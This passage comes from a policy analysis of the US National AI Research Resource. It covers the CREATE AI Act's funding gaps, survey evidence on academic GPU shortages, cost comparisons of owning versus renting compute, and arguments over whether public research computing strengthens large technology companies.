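The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and laboratories in computing, expressed unease about the bill in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). The bill set no funding level, and a new section allowed NAIRR to accept donations from companies. If Congress then provided no money, NSF would still be legally required to run NAIRR and would have to pay for it with money from other research. Donations were unlikely to make up the difference. The association questioned whether maintaining such a program without federal support would be prudent.

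The sponsors presented the same features as an advantage. Partners would contribute cloud computing, datasets, storage and models, so that NAIRR's "impact is achieved without requiring a massive new federal expenditure." A bill with no stated cost is also easier to pass when Congress is looking for cuts. MeriTalk describes the House bill as relying on donations instead of new appropriations, which slightly overstates it. The bill does not prevent Congress from appropriating money, and the free tier is based on the assumption that Congress will.

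The association was right about donations, as the pilot's paused cloud offers show. A university can't plan a year of research around hardware that a company may withdraw. The association's fear about NSF's budget hasn't yet come true, because Congress provided the $30 million and rejected the deep cuts for FY2026, but the same fear applies to FY2027. The substitute reduces the risk of an unfunded duty by letting NSF's director avoid the duty altogether. The Senate bill would still require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year, with or without new money.

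A stated funding level in the CREATE AI Act wouldn't have bound anyone, as the CHIPS and Science Act shows. But it would have given NAIRR's supporters a number to ask for each year and shown whether Congress had in mind something like today's pilot or something closer to the task force's plan. The committee was willing to consider large sums for other programs. On the day it approved the CREATE AI Act, it also voted 33 to 0 to approve the NSF AI Education Act, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates authorizes $1.055 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, subject to later appropriations.

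### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte has also tried to establish NAIRR through a much larger bill. On June 4, 2026, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, without formally introducing it. The draft would create a federal framework for regulating AI. It would also establish NAIRR in law by amending the 2021 defense authorization act, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

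The draft would also preempt state AI laws for three years, meaning federal law would override them. Preemption is far more controversial than giving researchers access to computing. A member of Congress who likes NAIRR but wants her state to keep its AI rules could readily vote for the CREATE AI Act, but with the larger bill she would have to accept preemption to get NAIRR or vote against both.

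Combining them could still help NAIRR. The Computing Research Association thought the CREATE AI Act would need to be part of a broader package to advance at all, because Congress rarely spends floor time on a small research bill. A major AI law would be such a package, but this one may be harder to pass than NAIRR alone. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that many observers considered it unlikely to get out of committee or through the House, given opposition from parts of the industry and from members of Congress. The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act separately three weeks after the draft appeared, which gave NAIRR a route that didn't depend on the fight over state laws.

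### What happens when this Congress ends

At the start of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025), an entry in an online bill tracker, still listed the committee vote as the latest action on the House bill, which by then had 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

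The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning, so the 29–0 vote no longer counts. A committee can approve a familiar text quickly, though, if its members still agree.

In the remaining weeks, negotiators' most plausible way to pass the CREATE AI Act is to add it to must-pass legislation, such as the annual defense authorization. The 2020 act that called for the NAIRR task force became law this way. If the bill expires instead, the pilot won't stop, since it has never depended on the bill. NSF can continue the pilot as long as the agency chooses to and Congress funds it, but supporters will have to ask for that money each year.

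## The case for and against public research computing

The yearly request for NAIRR money depends on four premises: academic researchers lack compute, this shortage harms the public, a program of NAIRR's size would help, and public provision is better than the alternatives. The evidence supports some of these much better than others.

### How much compute academics have

Universities still publish most AI research. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, counted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar tools, at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. Academics were the senior authors of 4,851 papers, and people in industry were the senior authors of 1,425. MacKenzie therefore goes too far in saying that only a handful of major technology companies can afford the tools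 that AI research requires (*CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation).

The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. In a survey of 229 first authors about 312 papers, roughly half the projects used between one and four. Four GPUs are evidently enough to get a paper accepted, but these figures probably understate the shortage because they leave out projects that groups dropped for lack of GPUs.

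For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions around the world in April 2024 about their access to computing. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a free GPU, and 41% had a cluster that couldn't run one job across several machines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four GPUs in a desktop computer. The sample is small, and the team recruited it by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

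An older CSET survey, from 2023, is less alarming. Academics reported about as much hardware use as industry researchers, and most did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company. However, they were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs were growing faster than their access. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were the most worried about it.

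Hardware in universities and companies has improved since then, though far more slowly than at the frontier. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from papers at three language-processing conferences. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median setup rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, a 14-fold increase. The 2025 figure is equivalent to about four of Nvidia's A100 chips, a 2020 design. At a doubling every five months, the compute used to train notable AI models would have grown roughly 4,000-fold over the same period. The two measures aren't quite alike, since training compute also grows when a company trains for longer, but the gap is clearly widening.

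Supporters of NAIRR also often cite industry's share of notable models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia. This is good evidence about who builds prominent models but weaker evidence of a shortage of research computing, because most academics aren't trying to build such models. The shortage seems real but uneven. It is worst for groups that need dozens of GPUs at once and for colleges that have almost none.

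### What the shortage costs the public

More compute does not reliably produce more influential research. From 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of the papers that Chen and colleagues could measure had 84% to 90% of the GPU capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and similar factors, they found that ten times the capability was associated with a citation percentile 3.5 points higher. Giving more GPUs to well-equipped groups therefore probably achieves little. But citations are a poor measure of public benefit, and they can't reflect the value of studies that never started.

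Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of the harm done when such studies are missing. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, researchers credited its success largely to one feature of its training. It took three years for controlled experiments to show that this feature mattered less than they had thought. Smaller groups might have corrected the mistake sooner if they had had enough compute to run the comparison. This is only one case, and the harm to the public was indirect.

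Whether NAIRR can prevent losses like this depends on how much compute the work needs. The same team measured how long it takes to train several older models from scratch. A model with one billion parameters (weights) takes 18 days on four A100s with well-tuned software, compared with 41 days on default settings. A model with 6.9 billion takes 170 days on the same four chips, which is too long for most students, but 32 days on eight H100s. The H100 run uses 6,144 GPU-hours, or about $15,400 at $2.50 an hour, which a NAIRR allocation can easily cover.

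Interpretability research usually starts from a finished open-weight model, so it avoids the cost of training but still needs enough GPU memory to hold the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters, about the largest size that developers have disclosed, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 25 of them, and in practice a team would want four eight-GPU servers. Compressing the weights can halve the memory they need, but may change what the team is trying to study. Using four servers for a month would take 23,360 GPU-hours and cost about $58,000. Researchers who can only borrow four GPUs have to study much smaller models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones.

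Academic researchers cannot train frontier-scale models with or without NAIRR. A researcher who wants to study how a dangerous ability develops while a company trains its largest model needs that company's cooperation, which no NAIRR allocation can replace. This dependence on companies also limits independent evaluation. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and 45 of the 95 only through an API, which lets users send a model questions and receive answers. To test an API-only model, researchers need usage credit with the company rather than GPUs.

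Independent evaluation is probably the best public-interest reason for NAIRR, because companies have a stake in what evaluations of their products find. Researchers who work as guests on company clusters can't always publish the results, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*. Public compute removes that obstacle for open-weight models, some of which are very capable.

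The shortage of computing for teaching is cheaper to fix. Experts interviewed for *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) described students who couldn't get GPUs even at universities with large computing centers, because researchers used most of the capacity. Many instructors turned to Google's free online notebooks, which don't suit advanced projects. The pilot's sample request for a class of 150 is 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $7,500, or $50 per student.

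Spreading access across regions is harder, because opening NAIRR to everyone won't by itself spread its benefits. NSF's shared national systems were open to everyone, but universities in the top research category, known as R1, used about three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*. Even among R1 universities, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in states that traditionally receive little federal research money, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere.

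A college gains little from access to a computing cluster if no one there can use it. The University of Memphis set up an NSF-supported GPU cluster in 2024 for a region that includes Arkansas, Mississippi and West Tennessee. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) reports that many students there had little computing experience, and that the project offered seed funding to get researchers started.

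### What $30 million buys

If the pilot's entire $30 million for FY2026 went to compute at $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would buy 12 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 1,370 GPUs around the clock for a year.

*AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on an AI research assistant for scientists, lists what cloud companies charged for an H100 in September 2026. Specialist GPU clouds charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour, while Microsoft and Amazon charged about $7 to $11. The same $30 million would therefore run 1,710 GPUs for a year at the cheapest specialist, but only 310 at the most expensive large cloud. Some of the money also has to pay for people. If the Operations Center's average of $7 million a year came out of the same sum, the remaining $23 million would run about 1,050 GPUs at $2.50 an hour.

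By industry standards, 1,370 GPUs is a tiny number. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had around 200,000 in 2025, almost 150 times as many, and the largest clusters have grown since. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so NAIRR's share would be about one part in 12,500. Even with ten times this budget, NAIRR would not let universities compete with the leading companies in training models.

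The sum is substantial by academic standards. It would pay for 240 projects of 50,000 GPU-hours each, the size of the pilot's sample research request. Split equally among 800 projects, it would give each 15,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what the 6.9-billion-parameter model needs. It would also roughly match the 1,360 newest-generation GPUs on the pilot's machines.

The sum leaves out in-kind contributions and the supercomputers that agencies fund from other budgets. Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged $50 million, more than a year's appropriation, but a dollar of credit can buy much less than a dollar of cash. Microsoft's $20 million would cover 1.8 to 2.9 million H100-hours at the large clouds' list prices, compared with 8 million at $2.50 an hour. NAIRR at its present size can plausibly help with small-scale training, interpretability and teaching, but NSF would get more compute for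 the money by spending it where compute is cheap.

### Owning, renting, borrowing and pooling

Researchers could get this compute in several ways, and no option is best on every count.

| | Cost | Control | Speed of renewal | Independence from large companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly owned machines | Lowest per hour if kept busy | Agency or university sets the rules | Slow | High in daily use, but the chips come from a few firms |
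| Commercial cloud credits | Usually higher per hour | Provider sets prices and terms | Fast | Moderate, if users can switch |
| Company donations | Free to researchers | Company can pause or end them | Fast while they last | Low |
| Pooled university capacity | Low if machines would sit idle | Host university comes first | Varies by university | High |
| Better compute market | Buyer pays the market price | Buyer chooses | Fast | Moderate, if there are many sellers |

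The best-known comparison of owning and renting is in Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a white paper for the task force that planned NAIRR. It compared the cost of the Summit supercomputer with that of renting equivalent machines from Amazon for five years at a 10% discount. Renting would have cost 7.5 times as much if the machines ran constantly and 2.8 times as much if use fluctuated widely. Amazon would have had to offer an 88% discount to match Summit. The estimate may leave out some of Summit's running costs, and its prices are out of date.

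Newer figures also show that owning hardware is cheaper than renting it, but by a smaller margin. In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000 and the cost of reserving one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. They also priced a machine with four H100s at $130,000, or $32,500 per chip. At a rent of $2.50 an hour, that chip pays for itself after 13,000 hours, about 18 months of constant use. Over five years, owning is cheaper if the chip is busy more than about 30% of the time. Including electricity, staff and space raises that threshold, perhaps by a lot at a small college.

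Comparisons between owning and renting computing can mislead. The University of Chicago's public dashboard, *Value Delivered*, estimates that 810,100 GPU-hours on a university cluster in 2026 avoided $2.7 million in cloud charges, or about $3.33 an hour. This estimate assumes list prices and excludes the university's spending on staff and power. The dashboard states both limitations, which most advocates of ownership don't do. Renting can hide costs too. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) points out that a university that moves to the cloud and cuts its computing staff may leave the same work to laboratory members who haven't trained for it. US universities typically buy cloud services for reasons other than saving money, such as handling a sudden peak in demand.

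One weakness of publicly owned machines is that they need replacing as they age. John Etchemendy, then co-director of Stanford HAI, told *Science* in January 2021 that a supercomputer center "would be obsolete within a few years". This was too pessimistic about Summit, which opened in 2018 and still supplied most of the pilot's capacity in 2024. But because the pilot relied on Summit so heavily, its retirement was a heavy loss. A few months after Etchemendy's remark, Stanford HAI settled on a compromise of buying cloud time at first, because a new public machine takes about two years to build, and testing public ownership for the longer term.

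Canada tried public ownership on a national scale. Compute Canada, a partnership of academic computing centers since replaced by a successor organization, spent about 125 million Canadian dollars from 2015 to 2019 on four large systems at universities. It had found that renting from the commercial cloud would cost four to ten times as much, and 40 times as much for storage. About 16,000 researchers used its machines. Every faculty member could get a basic share without competing, which was enough for many groups. For larger requests, 80 volunteer reviewers handled the 651 submitted in 2021 in about five months. Public ownership worked in Canada, but demand still far exceeded capacity because new machines required continued funding. In 2018 the organization estimated that it needed 90 million Canadian dollars a year for expansion, over three times its recent average.

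Company donations cost taxpayers nothing and can include models that no public machine could run. But companies control what they donate, as the pilot's paused cloud offers show. Donations also put evaluators in an awkward position, because a researcher who uses OpenAI's credits to test its models for safety problems depends on the company for more credits. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has punished anyone for bad results, but public funding would remove the worry.

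Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, proposes that the Operations Center test pooling. A university would lend spare time on its machines, put its own researchers first, and receive computing time, a share of funding or access to the resulting model in return. Klosowski has an interest in the idea because he founded a company-style AI infrastructure initiative, but he is right that hosts will drop out if they bear the electricity and staff costs and get nothing back. Timing is a harder problem. AI researchers everywhere work toward the same few conference deadlines, so universities will tend to have spare GPUs when others don't need them either. Pooling would suit classes and projects without tight deadlines better than urgent work.

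Better markets would help groups that have money but can't use it well. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) supports the White House's complaint about long contracts, and adds that on-demand renting works badly when many customers want the same chips. But most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, so a better market alone would do little for them.

### Does NAIRR strengthen the large companies?

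AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two organizations that study technology's effects on society, opposed the whole plan for a shared resource. They argued that only the large technology companies could supply enough computing for the plan, so NAIRR would have to rent from them. A program meant to "democratize" AI research would then send public money to the companies that already dominated it. Researchers would also learn to work with those companies' tools, which shape the questions researchers ask, and the government would find it harder to regulate firms it depended on. The two organizations wanted the money to go to scholarships, fellowships and research on AI's social harms, much of which needs little computing.

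Stanford's researchers replied in The Hill that the concentration had already happened and would get worse without a national research cloud. Companies can veto private research, and people with AI doctorates had become twice as likely to go into industry as academia. Shared access would at least give researchers outside industry some tools of their own. The white paper made a more modest case, conceding that the program alone would not shift power away from the technology industry.

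The pilot has partly disproved the objection that such a resource would depend on the industry's platforms. AI Now and Data & Society saw no plausible way to avoid this, yet more of the pilot's projects have used agency machines than company resources. The pilot still depends on industry for chips, since nearly all of those machines use Nvidia's. Its dependence would also grow if Congress cut NSF's budget for supercomputers and donations filled the gap. The objection is therefore a good argument for public machines over cloud credits, but a weaker one against NAIRR as a whole. Without NAIRR, a professor who needs 32 GPUs still has to get them from a large company, and has less bargaining power.

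The white paper also advised barring anyone with ties to a vendor from reviewing proposals. The pilot only partly follows this advice, since companies sit on its matching committee.

### Is private supply enough?

The fiscal objection is that companies already provide enormous amounts of compute, so the government doesn't need to. The British biochemist Terence Kealey argued more generally in his 1996 book *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* that public money for science largely displaces private money. Compute seems to fit his argument. According to Stanford HAI, global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, almost entirely without NAIRR, and several companies have given researchers free computing time.

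But a large supply doesn't help a project that nobody has a commercial reason to pay for. No company earns more because an outsider found a flaw in its model, or because a community college taught 30 students to train a small one. Stanford HAI makes the same point about basic research, whose commercial uses may be decades away and may benefit someone else. It cites an estimate by economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that innovation spending returns at least $4 for each dollar, even on very conservative assumptions. That figure is an average across all kinds of innovation, so Congress can't use it to work out what another GPU-hour is worth.

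This reply justifies public payment for compute but doesn't settle who should own the machines. The government could give researchers vouchers for any cloud provider, and Kealey's followers would presumably object to that less than to a federal supercomputer. The case for public ownership depends on cost and independence, and it holds only where demand is steady enough to keep the machines in use.

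A more difficult fiscal objection is that researchers may need other things more. In the CSET survey, heavy users of compute chose additional compute as a top budget priority more often than other respondents did. At an illustrative $100,000 each, $30 million would support 300 doctoral students for a year. A laboratory with four idle GPUs and nobody to run experiments on them would benefit more from one of those students than from any allocation of compute.
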